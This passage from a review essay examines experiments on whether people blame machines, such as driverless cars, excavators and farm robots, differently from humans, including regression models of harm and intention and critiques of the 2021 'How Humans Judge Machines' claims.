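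Chu and colleagues removed the difference in causes by writing a new story, based on the accident stories of Hidalgo's team, whose participants had also judged driverless cars more harshly. A supermarket's delivery vehicle, either driven by a human or fully automated, swerves to avoid another vehicle that suddenly changes lane. The delivery vehicle goes out of control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. Among 259 Chinese participants, average blame was 6.73 for the machine and 5.24 for the human, a gap three times as large as in the earlier experiment. But participants again rated the machine and its manufacturer as a single target, so this experiment can't separate blame for the vehicle from blame for its maker.

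The results from the new story also count against Liu and Du's explanation that crashes caused by machines arouse stronger negative feelings, which then increase blame. In Liu and Du's experiment, participants reported worse feelings about the machine's crash (7.81 compared with 7.04). With the new story, the feelings were almost identical (7.38 and 7.43), but the gap in blame was larger. Chu and colleagues also gave the new story to the language model GPT-4 in late 2023. Its average ratings were 6.72 for the machine and 3.80 for the human, a gap nearly twice that of the human participants. GPT-4 would therefore have been a poor substitute for human participants in measuring the size of the effect.

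### Before and after the facts

In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 people to act as investigators of a collision at a busy intersection. Either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had hit another car and injured its driver. The opening account deliberately left the cause unclear. The researchers measured blame before and after giving participants details that a crash story usually leaves out.

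At that point, participants gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 59.8. They then learned five facts, one at a time: whether the agent hit the other car intentionally, wanted to crash, could foresee the crash, was a capable driver, and tried to prevent the crash. The researchers randomly chose each answer. Average blame rose to 72.9 points, and the difference between the car and the taxi driver was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.475).

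Prevention effort, the last of the five facts, was new to this kind of research. Stojilović and colleagues included it to test whether people blame an agent less for trying and failing. Effort reduced blame for both kinds of agent, and more so when the agent was a capable driver. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in final blame that other factors left unexplained. In the 14 combinations of facts and agent that drew the most blame, the agent had always made no effort.

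Participants used most of the facts in the same way for both agents. The exception was intention, which added 11.9 points of blame for the taxi driver and 5.8 for the self-driving car. Contrary to the path model, participants blamed less capable agents 4.6 points more, probably because the researchers had described how well the agent drove in general rather than whether it could have avoided this crash. People may excuse a driver who had no way to stop in time, but they have less reason to excuse one who is bad at driving.

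The gap in blame disappeared once participants had the extra facts, which suggests that they had filled in the missing details differently for the car and the taxi driver, for instance by assuming a fault in the car. If people held machines to a stricter standard, the gap should have remained. This result calls for caution, though, because the initial gap was only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Half the participants also learned that the agent had caused the crash on purpose, a fact so striking that it could hide a small difference between agents. And even without a gap in blame between the car and the driver, participants blamed the self-driving car's company more than the taxi driver's company, giving them 68.4 and 34.8 points respectively.

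### Blame for breaking a rule

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, again used stories with two agents, but each agent acted independently and neither supervised the other. In three studies with 628 people in total, a human and a machine both contributed to a harmful outcome in driving, medicine or a military operation. The researchers varied whether each agent committed a norm violation, which means breaking a rule or standard of care that applies in the situation, whatever the outcome.

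Participants blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that followed it, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

This matches what Awad and colleagues found in their one-error stories, where participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, and it extends the result beyond cars. But studies of this size could easily miss a gap as small as the 2.6 points in the American national sample.

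### Why the results conflict

The table lists the features that might explain the disagreement. It includes the first experiment by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, in which 206 British participants imagined riding in a vehicle driven by either an experienced human or an automated system, and then judged six road incidents.

| Study | Who controls the vehicle or acts | Is an error stated? | Is a human supervising? | Who receives more blame? |
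|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, one error | Two drivers | Yes, by one driver | In some cars | No reliable difference |
| Awad and colleagues, two errors | Two drivers | Yes, by both drivers | In some cars | Human |
| Franklin and colleagues | One driver | Yes | No | Machine |
| Liu and Du | Two drivers | Yes, but described differently | Yes | Machine and its maker |
| Chu and colleagues, new story | One driver | No, another vehicle starts the accident | No | Machine and its maker |
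| Stojilović and colleagues, opening account | One driver | No | No | Machine |
| Stojilović and colleagues, all facts | One driver | Participants learn five facts | No | No difference |
| Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, first experiment | One driver | Left ambiguous | No | Machine in five stories, human in one |
| Meier and colleagues | Two independent agents | Yes | No | No difference |

The number of agents does not explain the pattern, because studies with two agents have found more blame for the human, more for the machine, and no difference. The human was blamed more in the stories where both drivers made a mistake and participants had to divide the fault between them. Meier and colleagues show that people do divide it, since blame for one agent reduces blame for the other. But in their studies the reduction was equal in both directions, so it can't explain why sharing a car reduces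 blame for the machine more than for the human.

A machine does not always receive less blame when someone else is also at fault. Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020) described a car hitting a jaywalking pedestrian, an accident for which both sides were partly to blame. Participants blamed the driver more if it was an AI. The pedestrian had no control over the car, so a machine may receive less blame only when a human inside the car was responsible for preventing the same mistake.

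There is evidence that a duty to supervise the car affects how much people blame the driver. Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, gave 250 people stories about drivers who were supposed to monitor their cars and take over if the automation failed. People who supervise a machine for long periods lose track of the road and may not have time to recover in an emergency. Participants accepted that the driver could hardly have avoided the crash but still blamed the driver most. In terms of the path model, they gave more weight to the driver's obligation than to the driver's capacity. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, a study of 396 people, found little blame for the users of fully automated cars, who have no duty to supervise.

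Supervision cannot fully explain why people blame the human more, because Awad and colleagues found that they also did so when the human was driving and the machine was supervising. Being the primary rather than the secondary driver changed the ratings by less than two points in four of their five studies. People may think that a human with any control over a car is in charge of it, whatever the official division of labour. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023) partly fits this idea. When a human drove with the help of an active AI assistant and crashed, participants held the assistant much less responsible than the driver, but they held the two about equally responsible when the journey ended without a crash.

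Whether the account states the error explains more of the results with a single driver. Participants blamed the machine more than a human when the opening account was vague or another vehicle started the accident, and the gap closed when they learned more. In the second study by Franklin and colleagues, the gap was clear in difficult situations, where readers might doubt that anyone could have avoided the crash, but inconclusive in simple ones. However, participants in their first study blamed the machine more even in simple situations, and all the team's stories described a mistake. Another problem, noted by Stojilović and colleagues, is that Hong's team and a 2016 study by Li, Zhao and others both made clear what had happened and who was at fault, but participants blamed the automated car more in Hong's study and less in the 2016 one.

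People's assumptions about what cars can do may explain some of these exceptions. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues found more blame for the human in only one story, in which a vehicle passed a stopped bus and met pedestrians who stepped out from in front of it. A person can infer that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road. In the other stories, such as one in which a child ran out between parked cars, the danger came suddenly, and readers may expect a computer to react faster.

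To test this, the researchers gave 200 people pairs of stories that differed in how much warning there was. In one pair, a pedestrian at the kerb either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away and steps backwards into the road. In another, two people at the roadside are either quarrelling fiercely or chatting pleasantly before one of them steps out. Participants blamed the machine more than the human when there was little warning, and blamed the human more when there was plenty. The reversal was small and only just significant (p = 0.032), but the researchers had predicted it.

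A general dislike of automated cars would not produce such a reversal. In the first experiment, participants' earlier trust in automated cars and willingness to use them were also almost unrelated to how much they blamed the machine. That earlier trust did strongly predict whether they would trust the car after the incident, so the measure could detect attitudes that mattered.

The results of Franklin and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this account. Their participants did not judge machines more leniently in novel situations, and they thought machines somewhat more likely than humans to make a mistake. If people blamed machines for falling short of superior skill, one would expect them to think machines less likely to make mistakes. However, the researchers asked about this only after participants had read several crash stories, which could have lowered their opinion of the machine.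 People could also expect more errors from a machine overall and still expect it to brake faster than a human when a child runs into the road.

*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* examined accidents in which the automated car was not at fault, and found that people spontaneously imagined what would have happened if its human occupant had had more control. A crash by a human driver prompts this thought less readily, because a human was already in control. Comparing the machine with a human who wasn't driving could add to the blame it receives, even when it is described as having made no mistake.

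None of the experiments in the table varied both whether a human shared control and whether the story stated an error. If people blame the machine more because they lack information, that extra blame should shrink once the story states exactly what went wrong, with or without a human in the car. If people instead treat any human who shares the driving as the one in charge, they should still blame the human more in a shared car, however much they know about the machine's mistake. The two-error stories of Awad and colleagues support the second prediction, though only weakly in the national sample.

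## Judged by outcomes or by intentions: the 2021 claim and its tests

Researchers who study dilemmas and crashes usually explain their results by something particular to the situation, such as a pilot's orders or a driver's duty to supervise. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) looked for a rule that would hold across many situations. They ran more than 80 agent-swap experiments with 5,904 people in the United States and concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Their full claim, which is slightly weaker, is that people judge a machine's act mainly by how harmful it seems, and a human's act mainly by harm and intention in combination. Their second principle is that people see human acts as either very intentional or hardly intentional, and machine acts as somewhere in between.

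The first principle could explain some of the mine and road results. People would be harsh on a machine that kills someone by accident, because its lack of bad intent would count for little. They would also want a machine to sacrifice one miner to save four, because fewer people die. However, when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the mine experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight and statistically insignificant difference between human and robot. They found a stronger difference only after making the person on the track a relative of the agent.

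### A tsunami, a grave and a falling tree

Hidalgo and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read seven or eight stories, either all about humans or all about machines. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version of a story. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong or right the act was. They also said whether they liked the human or machine in the story and whether they would have done the same.

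In one set of stories, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. When the attempt to save everyone failed and many people died, participants on average rated the politician's decision as more right than wrong and the algorithm's as more wrong than right. They also thought the algorithm's decision was more harmful, although the text described the same disaster. When the choice was to save half the town, participants judged the politician and the algorithm about equally.

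Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people expect a politician to try to save everyone, because a decent person would, and so they still approve if the attempt fails. A machine that makes the same attempt and fails may just look defective.

This fits the idea that people judge machines by outcomes, but a third version of the story fits it less well. When the evacuation succeeded and everyone survived, participants again judged the politician much more favourably than the algorithm. If only the outcome counted for a machine, participants should have rated an algorithm that saved a whole town very highly. A stricter test would compare the successful and failed evacuations, in which the agent makes the same choice and only luck differs, to see whether failure lowers ratings of the algorithm more than ratings of the politician. Hidalgo and colleagues compared the two agents within each ending,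 so that question remains open.

The clearest cases for the principle are accidents. Participants judged digging through the unnoticed grave more harmful and more wrong when an autonomous excavator did it than when a human driver did. They likewise judged the driverless car more harshly than the human driver in the falling-tree story. When the driver was human, participants were also more likely to say they would have done the same thing.

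Participants tended to rate these accidents as slightly more intentional when a machine caused them. Hidalgo and colleagues think people see an accident as bad luck when a human causes it and as an error when a machine does.

### Intended, unintended or in between

Hidalgo and colleagues drew their second principle from the intention ratings across stories. Human acts fell into two groups, one rated high and the other low, while machine acts formed a single group in the middle. People would therefore excuse a human more readily than a machine after an obvious accident, and a machine more readily than a human when the act looks deliberate.

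Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found a similar contrast in what participants wrote. They collected real cases of people seeing an AI do something wrong, then wrote nearly identical stories about humans. Participants tended to describe the human either as fully responsible or as someone who had made a mistake, and they more often described the AI as programmed. But participants rated the AIs as less intentional than the humans overall, so the study does not confirm that people see more intention in a machine's accidents.

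An average rating in the middle of the scale can also hide disagreement. If half the participants think a machine fully intended an act and the other half think it intended nothing, the average is the same as if everyone thought it half intended the act. In the second study of Maninger and Shank's *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (2022), 281 participants each read six short scenes in which either a human or a machine did something wrong, such as jabbing a dog to make it do tricks. They had to call each act intentional or unintentional, with no middle option. They called 81.7% of the human acts intentional, compared with 44.2% of the machine acts.

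People who have to choose are therefore split almost evenly over whether machines intend things. The same split may explain the middling averages that Hidalgo and colleagues found. If so, it may be that few people hold the middling view that the second principle describes.

### The moral function

To test the first principle across all the stories at once, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted a moral function for each kind of agent, which predicts ratings of wrongness from ratings of harm and intention. Ratings of harm and intention run from 0 (none) to 1 (extreme). Ratings of wrongness run from 0 ("extremely right") to 1 ("extremely wrong"), with 0.5 as neutral.

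They started from the general assumption that wrongness (W) depends in some way on harm (H) and intention (I), and that it may do so differently for humans and machines. Nobody knows the exact form of this relationship, but a Taylor expansion can approximate any smooth one by a sum of simple terms:

W ≈ c + B1·H + B2·I + B3·HI + B4·H² + B5·I²

The squared terms hardly improved the predictions, so Hidalgo and colleagues dropped them. They then replaced the constant c with a separate value for each participant, η, because some people judge everything more harshly than others. With an error term, ε, for whatever the ratings leave unexplained, the equation becomes:

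W = B1·H + B2·I + B3·HI + η + ε

B1 is the effect of harm when nobody intended anything, and B2 is the effect of intention when there is no harm. B3 is the amount by which harm and intention strengthen each other's effects. Raising harm from 0 to 1 therefore adds B1 + B3·I to the wrongness of an act, and raising intention from 0 to 1 adds B2 + B3·H.

Hidalgo and colleagues estimated these numbers from more than 27,000 responses. The table shows the simpler version of their model, which uses one constant for all participants. Allowing for differences between participants changed the numbers only slightly.

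| Agent | Harm (B1) | Intention (B2) | Harm × intention (B3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |

When an act is wholly unintended, harm adds almost twice as much wrongness for a machine (0.345) as for a human (0.182). When an act is fully intended, harm adds slightly more for a human (0.695) than for a machine (0.648). For the most harmful acts, going from no intention to full intention raises wrongness by 0.350 for a human and 0.135 for a machine.

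In the book's figures for these very harmful acts, intention still counts when people judge a machine, but less than half as much as when they judge a human. The figures therefore do not support Hidalgo's stronger statement, in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that people judge machines by an approach in which "intent is irrelevant".

The claim that people judge humans by their intentions is also too strong. Harm ratings alone explained more than 40% of the variation in how wrong people found an act, whether a human or a machine did it, while intention ratings alone explained at most 2%.

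Intention predicts so little by itself because the book's stories include good deeds, such as correcting an unfair hiring process. People see both good deeds and deliberate wrongs as intentional, so an act rated highly intentional can be rated very wrong or not wrong at all. This probably also explains why B2 is negative, since a harmless act is often a good deed, and intending it makes it better.

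The negative B2 gives a strange result for failed attempts. Hidalgo and colleagues describe Bob, who secretly stirs peanut butter into the soup of a colleague who is severely allergic to it. She drops the soup and comes to no harm. They consider it obvious that Bob deserves more blame than if he had innocently bought her a peanut butter sandwich that put her in hospital. But if people rate the soup incident as intentional and harmless, the fitted equation predicts that they will judge it less wrong than a harmless accident. The equation describes the stories it was fitted to, but can fail badly for other kinds of act.

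### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues later fitted the same equation to their nine stories about Alice. Eight of the stories came from the book, and in every one something goes wrong. Participants rated only how wrong the act was, so they could not rate it as good. In the analysis, 118 people read about a human Alice and 507 about a machine. The differences between the two groups were mostly in the same direction as in the book, but smaller.

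The two equations, again with one constant for everyone, are:

H: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

Suppose that people rate an accident as very harmful (H = 0.8) and almost entirely unintended (I = 0.1). The predicted wrongness is:

H: 0.161 + 0.163 + 0.037 + 0.018 = 0.38

Machine: 0.199 + 0.267 + 0.022 + 0.013 = 0.50

The machine's accident is clearly worse. If the harm is the same but people think the agent meant to cause it (I = 0.9), wrongness rises to 0.82 for the human's act and 0.77 for the machine's, so the human's is slightly worse. At this level of harm, the two are equally wrong when intention is about 0.67. The median intention rating in the study was only 0.2, so for most of the participants' judgments, the equations predict a harsher verdict on the machine.

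Intention also matters for the machine in this example. Acting deliberately rather than by accident adds 0.27 to the wrongness of the machine's action and 0.44 to the wrongness of the human's.

B2 is positive for both agents in this study but was negative in the book. The new scale and the absence of good deeds probably explain the change. In the flag story, for example, Alice cleans a bathroom floor with an old national flag. This does little harm, but people are likely to think it worse if she did it on purpose. Because the choice of stories can reverse a coefficient's sign, the sizes of the coefficients in the two studies are not directly comparable.

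The table gives a fairer picture of what counts in a typical judgment. It shows how much wrongness harm and intention would each add if one rose from 0 to 1 while the other stayed at its median rating (0.4 for harm and 0.2 for intention). It also gives the figures from the version of the model that allows for some participants being harsher than others.

| Agent and model | Effect of harm | Effect of intention |
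|---|---|---|
| Human, one constant for everyone | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Machine, one constant for everyone | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Human, allowing for harsher participants | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Machine, allowing for harsher participants | 0.29 | 0.32 |

In both versions, people give more weight to harm and less to intention when the agent is a machine than when it is a human. This difference is the better-supported part of the claim. But once the model accounts for some participants judging more harshly than others, intention counts at least as much as harm even for a machine, which would not happen if people judged machines purely by outcomes.

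### Machines with more agency

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why people would judge machines and humans differently. Their explanation is that people see less agency in a machine. If so, people should have judged the machine Alice more like a human when the descriptions gave her more agency.

Zhang and colleagues summarized the results in two equations, one for each level of agency:

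Low agency: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

High agency: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

The table applies them to the accident and the deliberate act from the worked example.

| Agent | Accident (H = 0.8, I = 0.1) | Deliberate act (H = 0.8, I = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.52 | 0.70 |

In both cases, the high-agency machine comes much closer to the human. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gap between the human equation and each machine equation across all combinations of harm and intention. The average gap was 0.030 for high agency and 0.068 for low agency, but they reported no margin of error for either. Describing the machine as more able to feel had no consistent effect on how people weighed harm and intention.

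The result is less secure than it looks in the table. The equations include only the coefficients that were significant both with and without the allowance for harsher participants. One omitted coefficient suggests that higher agency makes intention matter less when there is little harm. With that coefficient included, higher agency no longer increases the effect of intention at the median level of harm. The change is almost zero in the simpler model (+0.004) and negative in the other (−0.156). In both models, higher agency still makes harm matter less at the median level of intention. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that agency reduces the weight people give to harm than that it increases the weight they give to intention.

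Agency might also stand in for the perceived ability to understand norms. One of the questions that measured agency was whether Alice could tell right from wrong, and in the path model people blame only agents that they think can understand norms. A machine that seems to know right from wrong may seem a more appropriate target of moral judgment, whether or not it seems good at planning.

An earlier study by Shank and DeSanti (2018) also linked the perception of a mind to moral judgment. Participants read about seven real events, including one in which a passport photo system registered Asian people's open eyes as closed. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* reports that information about the algorithm made people more likely to think the AI had a mind, which made them see its act as more intentional and more wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' equations, by contrast, people judge a machine's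 accident less wrong when they see the machine as having more agency. The two results are compatible if agency lowers perceived wrongness when people see little intention and raises it when they see a lot. In the equations, the effect reverses at an intention rating of 0.53. Shank and DeSanti did not set out to test this reversal.

If the agency explanation is right, people should judge most existing AI systems by something close to the low-agency equation. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in agency. Yet they held a Tesla with full self-driving about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. People seem to hold some machines more responsible than the machines' perceived agency would suggest, so agency can't be the only thing that matters.

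### Problems with the equations

All these equations use participants' ratings of harm and intention to predict their ratings of wrongness. The researchers did not vary how harmful or intentional an act was within the same story. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that changing the agent affects all three ratings, and they call it a "heroic assumption" to put them in one model anyway.

In the falling-tree story, the pedestrian suffers the same serious injury whether a person or a machine is driving, but participants rated the driverless car's act as more harmful. The harm ratings used in the equations therefore partly reflect opinions about the agent. People who already disapprove of driverless cars might rate both the harm and the wrongness higher, which would create a strong link between the two ratings for machines, even among people who paid no special attention to the outcome.

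Another problem is that the level of intention varied with the subject of the story. In the book, the wrongs that looked deliberate mostly involved discrimination, and participants judged humans more harshly for them. The unintended wrongs were mostly accidents that injured or endangered people, and participants judged machines more harshly for those. In the equation, intention explains this contrast, but people might instead mind physical harm more from a machine and unfairness more from a human.

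Two of the book's stories support this suspicion. Both involve killing someone by mistake, and participants rated them among the most harmful and most wrong. They judged the machine more harshly than the human in these stories, although the general pattern suggests the opposite for such extreme cases. Neither research team included a term for the story in its equation, which would have helped to separate the effect of a story's subject from the effect of intention.

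The smaller effect of intention for machines could also come from careless or confused ratings. Most people know what it means for a driver to do something on purpose. Asked whether an excavator dug through a grave on purpose, they may be unsure what the question means and answer more or less at random. Random error in a predictor makes its effect look smaller than it is. With a single predictor, the relationship is:

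measured effect = true effect × (real variation ÷ total variation)

Zhang and colleagues found that, at the median level of harm, the effect of intention was 0.46 for the human and 0.28 for the machine. Random error in the ratings of the machine's intention could produce this gap even if participants applied the same standard to both agents. Suppose that the true effect was 0.46 for both, and that the ratings of the human's intention contained no random error. If only 60% of the variation in the ratings of the machine's intention was real and the rest was random, the measured effect for the machine would be 0.46 × 0.6, or about 0.28.

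Error in the intention ratings could also make harm look more important. People tend to rate deliberate wrongs as more harmful, so when the intention ratings are unreliable, some of intention's effect shows up as an effect of harm. The same error could therefore explain both the greater weight on harm and the lower weight on intention.

It is hard to tell how large this problem is. The simpler equation explained 51% of the variation in wrongness for the human but only 27% for the machine, as one would expect if the machine ratings were noisier. Much of this gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for some participants being harsher than others, so that part came from people disagreeing about how severely to judge machines in general. Both teams asked about intention only once per story, so they couldn't check whether people would give the same answer twice.

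### Varying intention and outcome directly

Maninger and Shank's second study independently checks whether intention counts for less in machines. They examined how well several judgments predicted blame, including whether the participant thought the act was intentional. Participants who judged an act intentional also assigned more blame, and this link was about as strong for machines as for humans (a nonsignificant difference of 0.027 on a standardized scale). For unfair acts, intention counted significantly more for the machine.

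This may not contradict the first principle, although it seems to, because the analysis held wrongness fixed. If intention makes a human's act more wrong than a machine's, and people blame whoever does the greater wrong, then most of the difference between humans and machines would be in the wrongness ratings, and this analysis would not detect it. The participants also decided for themselves which acts were intentional.

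Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers decide what the agent intended. In their crash study, Stojilović and colleagues randomly chose which participants would learn that the collision was deliberate. This information increased blame for the taxi driver about twice as much as it did for the self-driving car. Noisy ratings of intention and differences in the story's subject can't explain the result, because the researchers told everyone whether the collision was deliberate and used the same crash throughout. The result supports the claim that intention counts for less when the agent is a machine. Since every version ended with the same injury, the study can't show whether outcomes count for more.

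In Stuart and Kneer's story, a human, a corporation or a robot either knows or doesn't know that it is harming the environment, and the harm either happens or doesn't. This design let them measure the effect of the outcome for each agent separately. If people judge machines by outcomes, a robot should receive much more blame when the harm happens. Instead, when the robot knew about the harm, participants tended to blame it less if the harm happened than if it didn't. The difference was just short of significant (p = 0.053), and Stuart and Kneer called the pattern astonishing. This single result may be a fluke, but it doesn't support the idea that outcomes dominate judgments of robots. The study also doesn't test intention in the strict sense, because knowing that harm will follow is different from wanting it.

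*Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) comes closer to testing intention. Its third experiment used short animations in which a robot or a human had good or bad intentions, but it measured how much of a mind people saw in the agent, not how wrong they thought the act was. The paper's main finding was that people dehumanized harmful robots instead of seeing them as more humanlike. This complicates the agency explanation, since the harmful act itself may change how much of a mind people see in a machine.

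A more complete test would use the four cases, from harmless acts to successful harm, that psychologists already use to study judgments of humans. Li and colleagues prepared all four versions of stories about everyday objects such as a bicycle and sneakers. Researchers could have some people read each version about a human and others read it about a machine, then compare the effects of intention and outcome without relying on ratings of harm or intention.

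Accidents and failed attempts would be the most informative cases, because Zhang and colleagues' equations make opposite predictions about them for humans and machines. The table shows the predicted wrongness of an extremely harmful accident (H = 1, I = 0) and a fully intended attempt that does no harm (H = 0, I = 1).

| Agent | Accident | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Machine | 0.53 | 0.42 |

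People judge a human's failed attempt to do harm as worse than an accident, as the equation predicts. For a machine, it predicts the reverse, so people should object more to a kitchen robot that unknowingly serves a dangerous sandwich to someone with a peanut allergy than to one that tries to poison someone and fails. None of the nine stories about Alice includes a failed attempt, so this prediction goes beyond the data. It also changes with the version of the model, because the version that allows for harsher participants predicts that people will judge a machine's accident and failed attempt about equally wrong. But if people condemned the would-be poisoner more, as they do when it is human, it would be hard to maintain that they judge machines by outcomes.

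## Do people think a machine can mean it? Intent, knowledge and recklessness

If people give less weight to a machine's intentions, they may doubt that it has any. The guilty state of mind that criminal law requires can be wanting the harm, knowing that it would follow, or recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial risk and going ahead anyway. People who think a machine is incapable of any of these have a reason to blame it less than a human. But if people think a machine knew just what a human knew and still blame it less, something else must explain the leniency.

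### Jarvis and the groundwater

To separate these possibilities, Stuart and Kneer wrote a story about Jarvis, who manages the potato fields of a farming company. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm, or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis uses a new fertilizer that increases the yield but pollutes the local groundwater, and knows about the pollution in some versions but not in others. Many people fall seriously ill if the season is dry and the fertilizer stays concentrated, but nobody does if rain washes it away.

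Stuart and Kneer included the firm because people routinely blame corporations, although whether corporations have mental states is controversial. They expected participants to doubt that a robot really knew anything, and so to blame the human most, the firm less and the robot least.

Each of 513 Americans read one of the twelve versions. On seven-point scales, they rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. The table shows how much of the variation in each rating each of the three factors explained, after setting aside what the other factors explained.

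| Rating | Human, firm or robot | Jarvis knew or did not | People fell ill or did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.1% | 18.9% | 1.8% |
| Blame | 3.8% | 21.9% | 0.2% |
| Jarvis knew | 0.9% | 57.4% | 0.2% |
| Jarvis wanted it | 0.6% | 13.2% | 0.0% |

Participants thought the robot had about as much knowledge and desire as the employee and the firm, and they judged its action equally wrong. Only blame depended significantly on the kind of agent, and Jarvis's knowledge affected blame almost six times as much as the kind of agent did. The firm received nearly the same blame as the employee, so the difference in blame was mainly between the robot and the other two.

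Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human. The gap was clear in both versions in which people fell ill. It is less certain when nobody did, because *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) reports significantly less blame for a robot that knew about the pollution, but later describes the kind of agent as making little difference in the harmless versions. Summaries of the overall result also differ. Nguyen and colleagues describe blame as relatively similar for the three agents, while Kneer and Stuart's paper wrongly lists their own experiment among those in which people blamed an AI more than a human.

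In most cases, then, people attributed a guilty mind to the robot and still blamed it slightly less than the employee. The exception is the robot that knew about the pollution and made people ill. Participants were less inclined to say that this robot knew than that the employee did (p = 0.027), so doubts about its knowledge could explain some of the leniency.

Stuart and Kneer suspect that readers are first inclined to be lenient towards the robot, and that this affects their judgment of what it knew. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no human seems to meet the usual conditions for being blamed. Faced with such a gap once people have fallen ill, readers may play down the robot's knowledge and guilt because they want to keep looking for a human to answer for the harm. In an earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer also consider the idea that people use blame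 to teach. People might blame a robot that happened to cause no harm in order to make it more careful, but after a disaster blame the human whose behaviour most needs to change. They tested neither idea, and the drop in blame after harm is itself of borderline statistical significance. For the robot that knew, the paper gives a p-value just under 0.05 in one passage and just over it in another.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the equal ratings of knowledge and desire. The story stated that Jarvis knew, so participants who agreed may only have been repeating the text. Average agreement that Jarvis wanted the pollution was below the midpoint for every agent, since farm managers rarely want to pollute groundwater. Ratings that low left little room for a difference between humans and robots. When Maninger and Shank used wrongs that look deliberate, people called far fewer of the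 machine's acts intentional than of the human's. The draft also lists a question about whether Jarvis polluted the groundwater intentionally, but neither version of the paper reports the answers.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about knowledge than about intent. Stuart and Kneer cite a separate study by Kneer, in which people said that robots intended to deceive as readily as they said it of humans, and blamed both to similar degrees for lying.

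### When a robot counts as knowing the risk

In their study of recklessness, Kneer and Stuart reused the potato-field scenario but made Jarvis a robot in every version. Each robot is aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer will pollute the groundwater and uses it anyway, but the robots differ in what they can understand.

The simplest machine has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. The middle one has those two concepts as well, can converse, and forms hypotheses about what people think and feel, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. The most sophisticated one also has something like emotions. For example, it learns "distress" by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor.

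The 347 American participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it much less. Their ratings of the other two robots did not differ significantly, so the quasi-emotions had no detectable effect. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to treat a robot as reckless, and blame it accordingly, when it has a theory of mind.

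However, the design does not isolate theory of mind, because the middle robot also gained the relevant concepts and the ability to converse. A robot with no concept of human health can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health, whether or not it understands minds. Testing a robot that has the concepts but no theory of mind would show whether people require theory of mind or only the concepts.

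Even so, the experiment answers one doubt about the earlier one, that participants simply repeated what they were told. Every version said the robot was aware of the risk of pollution, but participants considered what it could understand when judging whether it knew of a risk to health. No version had a human Jarvis, so the results can't show whether people would treat the most capable robot like a person, though Zhang and colleagues found that judgments of their high-agency machine were closer to those of the human.

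Participants judged it about equally wrong for all three robots to use the fertilizer. Kneer and Stuart find this curious because people normally call only actions wrong, and participants seemed to doubt that the simplest robot was enough of an agent to deserve much blame. Perhaps some participants took "it was wrong for Jarvis to use the new fertilizer" to mean only that somebody should have prevented it.

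The robot's abilities also affected judgments of its owner. Participants thought the farming company more reckless, and its choice of farm manager more wrong, when it used the simplest robot. Kneer and Stuart interpret this as blame moving from the company to the more capable machines. But the difference in blame for the company was not quite significant (p = 0.055), and a simpler explanation is that it is more careless to leave fertilizer to a robot with no concept of pollution.

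### Giving the machine a personality

Kneer and Stuart changed what a robot could do. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tried to make an AI seem more like a person and tested whether people would then blame it more and the humans around it less.

In Joo's first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as one in which a photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had and divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived mind, the AI's share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's was about 3 points lower. This was only a correlation, so Joo next varied the AI's description.

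One of the new stories involved an AI that gave high-status staff priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants read a version that described the AI as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. Others read a version without these personal details. Among 163 people, the details raised blame for the AI by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale but did not significantly change blame for the programmer, the company or the government.

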